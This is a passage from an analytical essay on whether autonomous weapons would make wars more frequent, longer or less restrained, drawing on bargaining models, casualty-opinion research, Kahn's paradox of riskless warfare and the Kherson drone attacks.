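In *Этика автономных машин* ("The ethics of autonomous machines"), the Russian philosopher Kirill Martynov (2019) considers robots that could defeat an enemy without killing anyone. If nobody dies, he argues, there is no reason to sue for peace or to keep military operations away from civilians, and war begins to merge with police work. He thinks utilitarians who would approve of robots for reducing the number of victims overlook this possibility. In his view, the main problem with these weapons is their autonomy, not their power to kill.

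"No reason" is too strong. People in an occupied town would want the robots gone even if the robots had never hurt anyone. The occupier might be in no hurry, so Martynov's scenario is more like an endless occupation than an endless battle. If the robots do kill, the people under attack have strong reason to want peace, but the attacker's citizens may have little. How long the war lasts then depends on whether the defenders can hold out and whether they can hurt the attacker in some other way.

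In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues assume, more realistically, that machines spare the soldiers of the side that uses them. They grant for the sake of argument that the weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. They still expect trouble, because they think the deaths of an aggressor's own soldiers keep "a state of endless war" from being politically feasible. A strong state that attacks a weak one would face less anger at home. Two equally strong states might be readier to risk small clashes, any of which could escalate. With fewer soldiers and journalists on the battlefield, governments could also hide more of what happened there.

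Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that machines could reduce deaths in each war and still increase deaths overall. If they cut the deaths in a typical war from 10,000 to 6,000 but doubled the number of wars from ten to twenty, total deaths would rise from 100,000 to 120,000. Better engineering would not help, since governments would rely on the machines more as the technology improved. But most of this argument concerns how often wars start, and the remark about endless war is not supported by evidence on duration.

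Antonio Salinas, an American army officer who led soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq, suggests in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* (2024) that a lack of human casualties may give states "more staying power", especially in small wars, since nobody is likely to protest to bring machines home. He also argues that human units usually retreat or surrender long before they have lost the means to fight, whereas machines would keep fighting until they ran out of fuel, broke down or received other orders.

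### What cheaper war does to bargaining

Political scientists often explain war as a failure to bargain, an approach best known from an article that James Fearon, an American political scientist, published in 1995. Suppose that states A and B both want a province, which is worth 1 to each of them:

1. If they fight, the winner takes the whole province. A has a 0.6 chance of winning and B has a 0.4 chance.
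2. Fighting costs each side 0.2, counting deaths, money and damage in the same units as the province.
3. A can expect 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from a war, so it should accept any deal that gives it at least 0.4 of the province.
4. B can expect 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it should accept any deal that leaves it at least 0.2. A's share can therefore be as high as 0.8.

Any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8 is better for both sides than a war. The table shows how this range changes if machines reduce the cost of fighting to 0.05, for both sides or only for A.

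| Cost to A | Cost to B | Least A will accept | Most B will give A | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The range is always as wide as the two sides' combined costs. As long as war costs something, there is some deal that both sides prefer to it, so low costs alone do not make anyone fight. But they do make some existing arrangements unstable. Suppose each side holds half the province. If war costs 0.2, A would get less from fighting than the 0.5 it already has, so it leaves the border alone. If war costs 0.05, A would get 0.55 from fighting and has reason to demand more.

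A narrow range also makes misjudgements more dangerous. Suppose A, unsure of B's strength, thinks its own chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. B knows which is true, and A gets to make one final demand. If each side would lose 0.2 by fighting, A can demand 0.7, which B will accept even if it is strong, or 0.9, which B will accept only if it is weak. A strong B would fight over the higher demand, leaving A with 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so that demand would give A 0.6 on average. A therefore makes the lower demand, and there is no war.

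If each side loses 0.05 by fighting, a strong B will accept a demand of at most 0.55, and a weak B will accept at most 0.75. The bold demand gives A either 0.75 or a war worth 0.45, which again averages 0.6. This is now better than the 0.55 from the modest demand, so A takes the gamble and war breaks out half the time. Neither side is more aggressive or less informed than before, and A risks war only because a wrong guess now does it less harm.

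This supports the first half of what Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear, that wars will start more often. But the costs in the model include money, so a government that replaced soldiers with very expensive machines might not find war much cheaper. The model also counts only the costs that matter to whoever decides. A dictator who does not care how many soldiers he loses already has low costs, so machines would change his calculation less than a democracy's.

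### From starting a war to prolonging one

The model treats war as a single draw from a lottery, so the war has no length. To analyze duration, we have to divide the war into months and assign losses to each one. Suppose A's government believes that another month of fighting would improve its settlement terms by 0.02. It should settle now if its losses that month would be 0.03, but fight on if machines have cut them to 0.01.

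But B could spare both sides the month by conceding the 0.02 at once, so the war continues only if something stops B from conceding. Ciflikli (2018), in *Learning conflict duration*, describes two obstacles that earlier researchers used to explain long civil wars. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, so B may think A is bluffing. The second is that neither side can be sure its opponent will keep a deal. If B expects A to use the ceded land to launch the next attack, B may prefer to go on fighting even when fighting is expensive. Kant's fear that some methods of war destroy trust concerns this second obstacle, and weapons that nobody can recall after a truce could make it worse.

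The prediction that machines will prolong wars therefore holds only if they lower the monthly cost of fighting without shortening the war in other ways, and if the obstacles to a settlement remain. If the monthly cost halves but the war is decided in a quarter of the time, the war is both cheaper and shorter.

Autonomous weapons could also make war easier to wage and so lead to small conflicts that nobody would have fought before. Suppose ten wars that would have lasted 20 months each now last 24, but there are also ten new border clashes of two months each. The average length falls from 20 months to 13, even though every war that would have happened anyway has become longer. Researchers who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the weapons shorten wars.

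### Reasons to expect shorter wars

Machines might shorten wars by winning them faster. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan destroyed much of Armenia's armour and air defence around Nagorno-Karabakh with Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. The war lasted 44 days, whereas the previous full-scale war over the territory had lasted for years. Several thousand people, or close to it, still died on each side. Drones were only part of the reason for the quick victory, since Azerbaijan also had more money and more soldiers, but the war shows that a technical advantage can help end the fighting before public patience becomes a factor.

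Salinas's machines that never retreat could have a similar effect. A human army that flees a losing battle survives to fight again later, while an army of machines that fights to the last has nothing left if it loses. The war might therefore need fewer battles, though each might take longer.

Fighting also shows each side how strong the other is, which removes one of the obstacles to a settlement. If machines fight faster than people, the two governments may learn in weeks what would otherwise take them years. But engineers can change software overnight, which weakens this argument. A state that loses badly may reasonably hope that an update will let it win within a month, and the other side can't count algorithms as it might count tanks.

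An army can also run out of machines. If it starts with 12,000, loses 3,000 a month and receives 2,000 new ones, it will last a year. If the enemy destroys 6,000 a month, it will last three months. If production matches losses, it will never run out. Factories can build machines much faster than families can raise new soldiers, so exhaustion might take longer in a war of machines, but it might come sooner if the enemy bombs the factories or cuts off their supply of chips. Which happens depends on production and supply lines, and the argument from public grief does not help us to predict it.

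Ognjen Arandjelović, a computer scientist at the University of St Andrews, makes a more sweeping case for optimism. Arandjelović (2023), in *A case for “killer robots”*, argues that such robots would lead to fewer and less deadly wars, and that earlier writers on both sides missed this because they assumed that the robots would actually kill. His reasoning covers two situations:

- **Both states have robot armies.** Neither would risk its own people when machines could fight instead, and a battle between machines would achieve "very little, if anything at all".
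- **Only one state has a robot army.** The weaker state would be mad to fight, so it gives in without a battle. An unresisted occupation is undesirable, but the weaker state would have lost anyway, and this way its soldiers live. The stronger state's concern for its reputation makes such a takeover unlikely in most cases.

The first argument does not account for the purpose of the battle. If one robot army destroys the other, it can go on to take the province, where people live. If neither can win, the governments may stop fighting, as Arandjelović hopes, or they may keep replacing their machines because nobody is dying, as Martynov fears. Arandjelović offers no evidence about which is more likely.

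The second argument depends on both states knowing who would win, and Arandjelović says they would. Under the bargaining model, they should then avoid a war, with the weaker side making concessions. But states often disagree about who would win. Many observers expected Ukraine to fall within days in February 2022, and Russian leaders seem to have expected the same. People also fight against bad odds because they think surrender would be worse than a defeat with heavy losses.

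Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, responds to the fear that wars become more likely when soldiers are safe. Nathan Wood, a philosopher then at Ghent University, credits several of his replies to another philosopher, Maciej Zając. One is that many states could already wage wars without casualties of their own but choose not to. The United States could bombard most Caribbean countries into surrender, but refrains for political, economic and moral reasons. This is a fair point about wars of conquest, but such restraint is not reliable. One of Wood's examples is Grenada, which the United States invaded in 1983.

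Wood also argues that states unmoved by political and moral consequences, such as Russia, are usually unmoved by the deaths of their own soldiers. He objects that if we should reject machines because they reduce casualties, we should also reject body armour and field hospitals. Nobody would accept that, so critics of the machines need to argue that the size of the reduction matters, because a field hospital saves only some of the wounded, while a government that sends only machines has no wounded to save.

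Wood's most interesting suggestion is that states could give autonomous weapons to the victim of an attack. NATO governments sent Ukraine weapons but no troops because they feared a war with Russia. Wood thinks autonomous weapons could do much of what foreign troops would do, with less risk of escalation. He describes an anti-tank missile that a soldier would only have to fire in roughly the right direction, and defences that would hold one part of the front while Ukraine's soldiers fought elsewhere. Russia might declare such aid an act of war, but Wood doubts that any state would want a rule that made a state a combatant for selling simple munitions.

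Aid of this kind might keep the donor out of the war but make the war longer, because a country that would have lost in a month can now hold out for years. That isn't necessarily bad, since the shorter war would have ended in conquest. Wood similarly points out that some wars ought to happen. He writes that after nineteen American servicemen died in Somalia in 1993, there was no political will to intervene in Rwanda the next year, when killers murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. If machines would have made an intervention possible, then many people died because of the reluctance that Kant praised in citizens.

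### Casualties and public support

The prediction of longer wars depends on casualties turning people against a war, and there is good evidence that they do. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller compared polls on the Korean and Vietnam wars with American casualties. In both wars, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties increased tenfold. Going from 100 casualties to 1,000 therefore reduced support as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If the same pattern held for an army that used machines and suffered a tenth of the casualties, support at any stage of the war would be about 15 points higher.

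That is a rough calculation from two wars fought by one country. Casualties also accumulate over time, so people may have been reacting partly to each war's length or lack of progress. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue in *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009) that Americans tolerate casualties much better when they expect to win. A war of machines that was plainly failing might therefore lose support even though no soldiers were dying.

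Public opinion is also slow to end a war. By August 1968 most Americans told Gallup that sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, but the last combat troops did not leave until 1973. Still, democracies may tire of war sooner than other states. The political scientists Scott Bennett and Allan Stam found in 1998 that democracies tended to win early, and that those that did not became increasingly willing to settle for a draw. This roughly fits Kant's argument, although the study did not test whether casualties were the reason.

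Other researchers have studied drones directly. Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, thinks politicians worry less about using force when they can avoid "the political consequences of the condolence letter". James Igoe Walsh, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, quotes Singer and has tested this idea for years. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke report a series of survey experiments on Americans and conclude that drones have had "important but nuanced effects" on support for military action.

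Walsh later found a problem with such experiments. People who read that the army will use drones may infer that the area is too dangerous for troops, and this guess could affect their answers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore ran three new experiments in which participants learned that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. Support for the attack did not differ between the two. McDonald and Walsh conclude that earlier studies may have overstated how much drones increase support.

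This result counts against the idea that safe weapons make the public eager for war, but it is much weaker evidence about how long wars last. The participants judged an attack that had not yet happened, so no one had died under either policy. On Mueller's account, the difference between the policies would appear later, as the ground troops began to die. To test that, researchers would have to give participants news from successive months of a war, with rising casualties in one version and only broken machines in the other.

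America's drone campaign in Pakistan, which ran from 2004 to 2018, looks like the kind of long campaign that critics predict. America carried out more than 400 strikes with hardly any danger to the pilots. Political Violence at a Glance, a blog by political scientists, reported that approval of drone strikes had consistently averaged 60 per cent or more in American polls. But the campaign was tied to the war in Afghanistan, which lasted even longer although more than 2,000 American soldiers died in it. NATO lost nobody in combat when it bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, yet that campaign ended after 78 days because the Yugoslav government gave in.

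### What the history of long wars suggests

Studies of many wars suggest that their length depends heavily on things other than public grief. In 1996 Bennett and Stam examined wars between states from 1816 to 1985 and found that the armies' strategies, the terrain and the balance of forces did much to explain how long the wars lasted. Most other research concerns civil wars, but it may still be useful here because Cunningham and Lemke (2013), in *Combining civil and interstate wars*, found that most of the factors they studied had similar effects on how both kinds of war begin, how long they last and how they end.

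Military technology seems to affect civil wars mainly through how each side chooses to fight. In *Does Warfare Matter*, Laia Balcells and Stathis Kalyvas sort civil wars by "technology of rebellion", meaning how strong the government and the rebels are and how their forces interact. They find that irregular wars, in which weak rebels avoid open battle with a stronger army, last significantly longer than other types. Conventional wars, with front lines and heavy weapons on both sides, are deadlier on the battlefield. Civil wars overall have been getting shorter and deadlier.

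The long wars in this comparison had less deadly battles, which fits the critics' prediction, but they lasted for a different reason. Irregular wars drag on when the rebels are hard to find, whether or not the government's soldiers are safe. Autonomous weapons could also lengthen wars this way. An enemy who could not survive in the open against machines might hide and stage ambushes, and perhaps attack civilians, so a war that would have ended in one defeat might go on for a decade.

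Replacing soldiers with machines has also made it harder for armies to learn from local people. Nineteenth-century armies took supplies from the areas they fought in, so they had to deal with the inhabitants, while the mechanised armies that followed the First World War brought their own fuel and spare parts. Governments won most of their wars against insurgents in the nineteenth century but increasingly failed to in the twentieth, and some researchers think this loss of contact explains the change. If they are right, an army of machines that had no contact with local people could end up fighting a very long war. However, the evidence is about who won, and it offers only weak support for conclusions about how long the wars lasted.

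Civil wars have also tended to last longer when the government imported heavy weapons. That may be because the weapons helped the government keep fighting, or because governments that expect a long war buy more of them. The studies that found this compare tanks, artillery and aircraft with lighter arms, and none of them covers a war in which machines chose the targets.

### Drones and casualties in Ukraine

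The war in Ukraine has involved drones on a larger scale than any earlier war. Ukraine alone made roughly two million in 2024. In early 2025 Roman Kostenko, who sits on the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said drones were causing about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. By September 2026 the war was in its fifth year.

The war in Ukraine has also been bloody. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties since the full-scale invasion began, including as many as 325,000 dead. It put Ukraine's casualties at 500,000 to 600,000, including 100,000 to 140,000 dead. Both governments conceal or understate their losses, so the true figures could be well outside these estimates. British officials, relying on Ukrainian counts, put Russian casualties at about 250,000 in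 2023 and 430,000 in 2024, so they rose while drones were becoming more common.

The long war in Ukraine therefore does not confirm that wars last longer when machines keep soldiers out of danger, because the many drones used there have not done that. Drones took some people out of danger, such as the scouts and drivers replaced by ground robots, but put many others in more danger by finding and killing them. A defender of Arandjelović's view could reply that armies made up entirely of robots would leave no soldiers at the front to kill. So far, though, armies have added drones to their infantry instead of replacing it, because they still need soldiers to hold ground.

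Drones may also have prolonged the war in Ukraine for reasons unrelated to whether voters feel its harm. Both armies use them to watch a strip of land many kilometres deep on both sides of the front, so attackers cannot gather in large numbers without being seen and hit. Advances are slow and bring heavy losses, and neither army has been able to win decisively. Drones also helped Ukraine make up for its shortage of shells and soldiers, and so avoid a defeat that would have shortened the war.

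The Russian government's behaviour fits Wood's claim that some states can bear heavy losses. It has relied largely on prisoners and on volunteers, whom it pays large bonuses, and it has punished public criticism of the war. These methods reduce the political damage from soldiers' deaths without preventing any. A government that can do this may have less need to replace soldiers with machines to avoid public opposition, though it may still want machines when volunteers run short.

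### Safe soldiers and absent judgement

Autonomous weapons can change whether an army's soldiers are in danger and whether a person picks each target. An army can change either one without the other.

| | A person picks each target | Software picks the targets |
|---|---|---|
| **The army's people are in danger** | Infantry with rifles | Crew of a ship that a Phalanx gun is defending |
| **The army's people are far away** | Pilots of long-range drones | Officers who launch autonomous munitions from a distant base |

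The argument from Kant about the burdens of war concerns the danger to a country's own soldiers. A voter whose son flies a drone from Nevada has no more reason to fear losing him than one whose son launches autonomous munitions from there. Nearly all the evidence also concerns danger to soldiers. Mueller counted casualties, the survey experiments compared remotely piloted drones with ground troops, and most drones in Ukraine attack targets that an operator has picked. If this evidence shows that keeping soldiers safe prolongs wars, it counts against remote control as much as against autonomy.

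The remedies differ in the same way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armies to send autonomous weapons into combat only where there is also "a meaningful human battlefield presence". That would keep some soldiers at risk even if software chose every target. Ideally, they would also ban weapons that make a lethal decision without a person's direct involvement. An army could obey that ban and keep its soldiers just as safe by using remotely piloted drones for everything.

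Autonomy indirectly affects how much danger soldiers face. Pilots of small drones in Ukraine often work within a few kilometres of the front, and the enemy hunts them. Software that needed no radio link would let them launch from further back, or let one person launch a hundred drones instead of flying one. Jamming and the number of trained pilots limit remote control, so an army that wanted to remove nearly all its people from the front would probably need autonomous weapons.

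Removing human judgement could prolong a war even if every soldier were already safe, because soldiers sometimes help to end wars by refusing to fight. In 1917 large parts of the Russian army deserted or stopped obeying orders, and in 1918 German sailors at Kiel mutinied when their commanders planned a last battle with the British fleet. Fear of death played a large part in both, but soldiers, including pilots at distant bases, can also refuse because they think a war is wrong or pointless. A government with autonomous weapons needs far fewer people to cooperate.

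Even without a mutiny, pilots limit how much remote war a state can wage. In 2015 the US Air Force had to cut its daily drone patrols from 65 to 60 because overworked crews were leaving faster than it could train new ones. The air force wanted to keep flying, and voters had not demanded fewer patrols. If software had flown the drones, resignations would not have forced the cut.

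## Whether shared human risk keeps war within limits

Machines that keep soldiers safe could change who gets attacked in a war. When both armies send people to the front, each has enemy soldiers it can lawfully attack. If one army sends only machines, its enemy may look for human targets elsewhere. In "The Paradox of Riskless Warfare" (2002), the American legal scholar Paul Kahn argued that an army in no danger may lose its right to kill enemy soldiers.

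### Kahn's paradox

Kahn was writing three years after NATO bombed Yugoslavia without losing anyone in combat. Simpson (2015), in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, and Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, both build on his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death. They fight because their governments tell them to, so the enemy cannot justify killing them as a punishment.
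2. They may kill each other because each is defending himself against the other.
3. An army that faces no danger is not defending itself.
4. So it cannot rely on the usual permission to kill, and its enemies "are no more appropriate targets than non-combatants".

The second step is close to Walzer's explanation of why soldiers may attack each other. The paradox is that every army tries to protect its soldiers, but an army that succeeded completely would no longer be entitled to fight.

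Kahn concluded that such an army should behave like a police force. As Simpson explains, soldiers may bomb an outpost full of people who are not endangering anyone at that moment. Police may shoot only to stop an imminent threat to someone's life, and must otherwise arrest suspects and bring them to trial.

A well-hidden sniper is in almost no danger from the man he shoots, yet few people think this makes the shot unlawful. Kaempf avoids this difficulty by requiring mutual danger only between the two armies as a whole. On his view, the officer who sends a munition to attack the infantryman in the wood can be perfectly safe, as long as the infantryman's army is a real danger to the officer's.

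Kaempf leaves open how much danger is enough. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with Maxim guns killed about 11,000 men and lost 48. Historians usually estimate that it had roughly 26,000 soldiers and its enemy 52,000, which would mean that about one in 540 of the British-led soldiers died, compared with one in five of their opponents. It would be strange if the gunners' right to fire had depended on those 48 deaths.

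Unequal risk is also much older than the machine gun. Greek infantrymen despised Persian archers for killing from a safe distance, and in 1139 a Church council forbade the use of bows and crossbows against Christians. Armies went on using both, and later used artillery and aircraft. Defenders of drones and autonomous weapons often cite this history to argue that nothing new is happening. It does show that soldiers and lawyers have never treated equal danger as a condition of lawful killing. But Omdurman counts against unequal war, because the victors also killed many of the wounded. Kaempf notes that Europeans of the time did not think the rules of war protected people they called savages, so they did not ask what justified such one-sided killing.

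Kahn's principle has another odd consequence. Suppose a rich state's machines are fighting a poor state's soldiers, who cannot hurt anyone on the other side. According to Kahn, the machines may not kill them. Then the poor state's agents blow up a bus in the rich state's capital. If this restores mutual danger, the soldiers become legitimate targets because of an atrocity they had nothing to do with. If Kahn replied that only danger between soldiers counts, a state would have less right to defend its civilians the better it protected its soldiers.

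### Whether danger creates a right to kill

The second step of Kahn's argument is open to a more basic objection. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* describes a case in which a villain attacks you without excuse and fails to overcome you at once. When you fight back, his life is in danger too. If mutual danger gave people a right to kill, he would have a right to kill you in self-defence. Thomas Hobbes accepted this conclusion, but almost nobody has since.

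The example suggests that a person's liability to attack depends on what he has done, not on whether he endangers his attacker. McMahan holds that a soldier becomes liable by fighting for an unjust cause, while under the law he becomes liable by belonging to an army. On both views, the infantryman's liability stays the same if the officer who launches the munition moves from a trench to another continent.

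Simpson thinks a version of the paradox survives even on McMahan's view, because self-defence does not require killing a soldier who poses a negligible threat, even if his cause is unjust. This is correct, but soldiers also defend other people. The infantryman may pose no danger to the officer but seriously threaten a village behind the officer's lines. We therefore need to know who would be hurt if the munition did not attack him. If the machines are protecting the village, killing him may save its inhabitants. If they are invading his country with no people behind them, he can only break equipment, and killing him protects property and speeds up the advance. Kahn's argument is much more convincing in the second situation.

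This still does not mean the army should act as police. Simpson imagines an aggressor's troops gathering in a camp near the border. A police force could not bomb the camp, so it would have to wait for the attack or go in and try to arrest everyone. The people sent in would be back in danger, because they were safe only while their side was using its superior weapons. Simpson finds it "almost perverse" to demand that they give up this safety for the sake of an unjust aggressor.

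He thinks this objection would fail if armour made soldiers on the ground nearly invulnerable, because they could then make arrests without much risk. This reasoning applies even better to robots. A ground robot could approach the infantryman and order him to put down his rifle, and if he shot at it, the army would lose only a machine. Kahn's argument may therefore support a duty to try capture first, which would become stricter as machines improved. But an army can't send a robot through a minefield to each enemy soldier, and a robot that takes prisoners has to recognise surrender. Simpson also stresses that good policing would not excuse a state that had no right to use force.

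### Protecting one's own soldiers

Bradley Strawser reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Kahn. In "Moral Predators" (2010) he argues that soldiers do not owe their enemies a chance to kill them, and that a commander who gives someone a worthwhile task must not expose that person to a risk of death that achieves nothing. A commander should not send a person to defuse a bomb if a robot could do it just as well. Strawser thinks the same is true of a pilot whom a remotely piloted drone could replace, as long as the war is just and the drone can fight equally well.

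Ulgen sees this kind of protection as a moral failing. She objects to a hierarchy of dignity that puts the soldier whom a machine replaces above the target, and she adds that using the machine "selfishly protects your own combatants from harm at all costs". Since Kant holds that everyone has equal dignity, she must mean that the state treats its soldier as if he were worth more than the target.

A state can protect its own soldiers without ranking them above other people. It begins to rank people when it makes its soldiers safer by putting someone else in more danger. A father who buys his daughter a bicycle helmet is not saying that she matters more than the children next door, but they would have a complaint if he had traffic diverted from her route to theirs. "At all costs" is therefore the important part of Ulgen's charge, but machines don't have to be used that way.

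In 1999, NATO's pilots shifted some of their risk to civilians. Flying high kept them clear of Yugoslav air defences but made it harder to identify targets. On 14 April they bombed a convoy of refugees near Gjakova and killed about 70 people. Walzer thinks soldiers must accept some extra danger to avoid harming civilians. Strawser can agree, because a risk that saves civilians is not needless. It is hard to specify how much risk soldiers should accept because, as McMahan notes, nobody knows the relevant probabilities even approximately.

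The choice is much easier with a machine, which can fly low without risking the lives of anyone on its own side. An army that uses machines therefore loses a common excuse for harming civilians. Whether civilians benefit depends on whether commanders are willing to lose machines to protect them. Commanders who have only a few expensive machines may guard them as carefully as they would guard pilots.

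### Whom the weaker side attacks instead

Simpson says that large technological gaps push weaker sides towards terrorism against civilians, though he leaves the evidence to other writers. The reasoning is that a side unable to hurt the enemy's soldiers can put pressure on the enemy only by attacking something else.

Events during the American drone campaign in Pakistan provide some support for the idea that remote killing provokes attacks elsewhere. In December 2009 a suicide bomber killed seven Americans at a CIA base in eastern Afghanistan that helped to run the campaign. In a video recorded beforehand, he called for revenge for a Pakistani militant leader killed in a drone strike. In May 2010 Faisal Shahzad, an American citizen born in Pakistan, left a car bomb in Times Square in New York. It failed to explode, and he gave the drone strikes as one of his reasons. But Patrick Johnston and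 Anoop Sarbahi reported in 2016 that drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks there. Shahzad's case shows that remote killing can provoke attacks on civilians far away, but not that it increases such attacks overall.

In Kosovo, Serbian forces drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians from their homes while NATO's aircraft were mostly out of reach. This also fits the prediction, but the expulsions had started before the bombing and served Serbia's aim of controlling the province. NATO also widened its range of targets, attacking bridges, the electricity grid and the state television building in Belgrade. A side whose soldiers are safe may also attack infrastructure if strikes on the enemy's army do not bring a quick result.

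The Second World War is strong evidence against relying on shared danger to keep war within limits. After the fall of France in 1940, Britain had no army that could reach most German soldiers, and it came to rely heavily on bombing cities, as the prediction would lead us to expect. But the aircrew were in great danger too, and more than 55,000 of the roughly 125,000 who served in Bomber Command died. The bombing of German cities still killed several hundred thousand civilians.

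Heavy losses may even make governments more willing to attack civilians. In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), the political scientist Alexander Downes examined wars between states since 1816 and found that governments often attacked civilians when they were desperate to win or to save their own soldiers' lives. Their other main motive was to annex land and remove the people living there. If Downes is right, autonomous weapons could make the side that has them less desperate and an enemy without them more desperate, but they wouldn't protect civilians from a government that wanted their land.

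### Machines on one side and on both

Suppose a state sends only machines into a neighbour's border province, which the neighbour defends with infantry. Then suppose the neighbour replaces its infantry with machines too. Different people are in danger in the two cases, and each government faces different pressures.

| | Machines on one side | Machines on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger at the front | The defender's soldiers and the province's civilians | The province's civilians |
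| People in danger elsewhere | The defender's civilians; the attacker's people only if the defender's weapons can reach them | Crews, factory workers and other civilians in both countries |
| Human targets the law still allows | The defender's soldiers; the attacker's officers and crews | Officers and crews on both sides |
| Practical restraint on attacking civilians | Fear of retaliation, but mainly on the defender's side | Fear of retaliation on both sides, if each can reach the other |

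In the one-sided case, the defender's lawful targets are mostly deep inside the attacker's country. The defender may attack the bases that launch the machines, the officers who direct them and the factories that build them. A factory is a military target even though its workers are civilians, but the defender has to count their likely deaths when judging whether an attack is proportionate. A war over a border province can therefore spread to the attacker's cities without either side breaking the law. Bombing a market there would still be a crime, even if the defender had no other way to hurt the attacker.

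The attacker also has less reason to treat prisoners well, because none of its own people are in enemy hands. The political scientist James Morrow found in 2007 that states in twentieth-century wars were more likely to obey the laws of war when their enemies did. Brand bases the duties between enemies on mutual recognition, but an army may also spare prisoners out of self-interest, to protect its own captured soldiers.

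When both sides use machines, the people who live in the province may be the only ones near the fighting. The law protects them as much as before, but there are no soldiers whose deaths might persuade a government to give in. Thomas Schelling, an American strategist, observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that armies usually had to defeat the enemy's forces before they could hurt its population at will. If one side's machines destroy the other's and the loser still refuses to make peace, the winner can occupy the territory, cut off power and supplies, or attack people. Civilians could therefore be in danger from robots that kill as well as from the non-lethal ones that Martynov imagines. The bargaining model adds up all the losses from war, but here it matters greatly whether soldiers or civilians suffer them.

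Machine armies also depend on electricity, computer chips and communications that civilians need. An attack on a power station that supplies a drone factory may be lawful and still cut off power to a hospital. The principle of proportionality limits such attacks, and in one respect it should be easier to apply strictly, because a commander with no soldiers in danger cannot justify civilian deaths by saying that the attack would save his own troops. But if an attack on a depot would destroy 500 machines and kill 20 civilians, he could still argue that the machines were about to attack a town. He could also argue that destroying them would win the battle, since a military advantage need not save lives.

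Fear of retaliation might restrain both governments. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas but never used it in battle against each other, partly because each expected the other to retaliate with gas. Shared danger can therefore limit a war even when civilians bear most of it. But the two governments bombed each other's cities for years, so civilians cannot depend on this restraint.

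### The drone attacks in Kherson

Russian troops withdrew from the Ukrainian city of Kherson to the opposite bank of the Dnipro river in November 2022. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian drone units had been attacking civilians in and around the city since July 2024, along more than 100 kilometres of the river. The attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds more. Pilots had dropped explosives on people walking, cycling or travelling by car, and also attacked ambulances.

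The pilots could see their victims on live video, and Russian Telegram channels published footage of many of the attacks. The commission concluded that the attacks were deliberate and widespread and amounted to war crimes and to murder as a crime against humanity. In October 2025 it extended its findings to an area stretching more than 300 kilometres across three provinces. It also found that the attacks had forced thousands of people to leave, which it classed as forcible transfer, a crime against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians and did not cooperate with the inquiry.

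The pilots in Kherson had a close view of their victims from some distance away, although critics of remote warfare often assume that a distant killer cannot see his victim as a person. The pilots used that view to follow people and choose when to strike. Seeing a victim can make a soldier hold his fire, as it did at Anzio, but it can also help him hunt. The inquiry investigated attacks, so its findings do not show how often a pilot saw someone and flew on. Russian soldiers have also executed prisoners standing in front of them, and the findings cannot show that distance made the pilots crueller without a comparison with similar troops at closer range.

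The danger that soldiers on both sides faced did not protect the people of Kherson. Russia's army was suffering very heavy casualties at the time, and Ukrainian forces hunted its drone pilots. The Russian army was also able to kill Ukrainian soldiers, so a lack of military targets does not explain its attacks on civilians.

The case cannot show what autonomous weapons would do, because a person flew each drone and chose whom to attack. Software that reliably recognised civilians and blocked attacks on them would have prevented these killings, but software programmed to attack anything moving in the streets would have carried them out without needing willing pilots. An inquiry might also have found it harder to prove that such an attack was deliberate. In Kherson, the footage showed what the pilots had seen before they struck. The commander of an autonomous drone could claim that it had mistaken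 a cyclist for a soldier, and investigators would need the drone's instructions and records to find out whether he was lying.

### Who can build the weapons

How common the one-sided case becomes depends on who has autonomous weapons. Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit humanitarian worker who has spent years in conflict-affected parts of Nigeria, expects them to be used first against people who cannot build them. Owuamanam (2026) notes that the United States, China and Russia accounted for just over half of the world's military spending in 2025, and that a handful of firms in those countries decide what gets built. Small advantages in speed and lethality can grow, so the gap may widen. Delegations from poorer countries have warned that their own populations are likely to become test subjects for stronger states' AI-enabled weapons.

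Owuamanam compares autonomous weapons with the Maxim gun, which British colonial forces used against the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe in 1893. He says the imbalance produced massacres and supported a century of domination. The comparison is fair as a warning about what armies may do when they face little danger. But the law now protects people whom colonial governments excluded from it, so an army that behaved the same way today would commit crimes by its own stated standards.

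Military spending only roughly indicates who can build these weapons. Satellites, advanced chips and large stocks of training data favour rich states, but a small drone that recognises a few kinds of target needs far less. Ukraine has become a major drone producer during the war, although its economy is much smaller than Russia's. Owuamanam expects rich states to lose their early lead. He reports that fewer than ten countries had armed drones in 2010, that more than forty have them now, and that over 65 armed groups have drones of some kind. Autonomous weapons may spread in the same way.

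If they do, many wars will fit neither the one-sided nor the two-sided case. A government might have good machines and an armed group might have cheap ones, with people still fighting on both sides. The group would probably have no large factories or power stations to lose, so the threat of retaliation might do little to restrain it. If the government could not find the group's fighters, it might attack the villages where it believed they were hiding.

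## Dignity in law, public opinion and diplomacy

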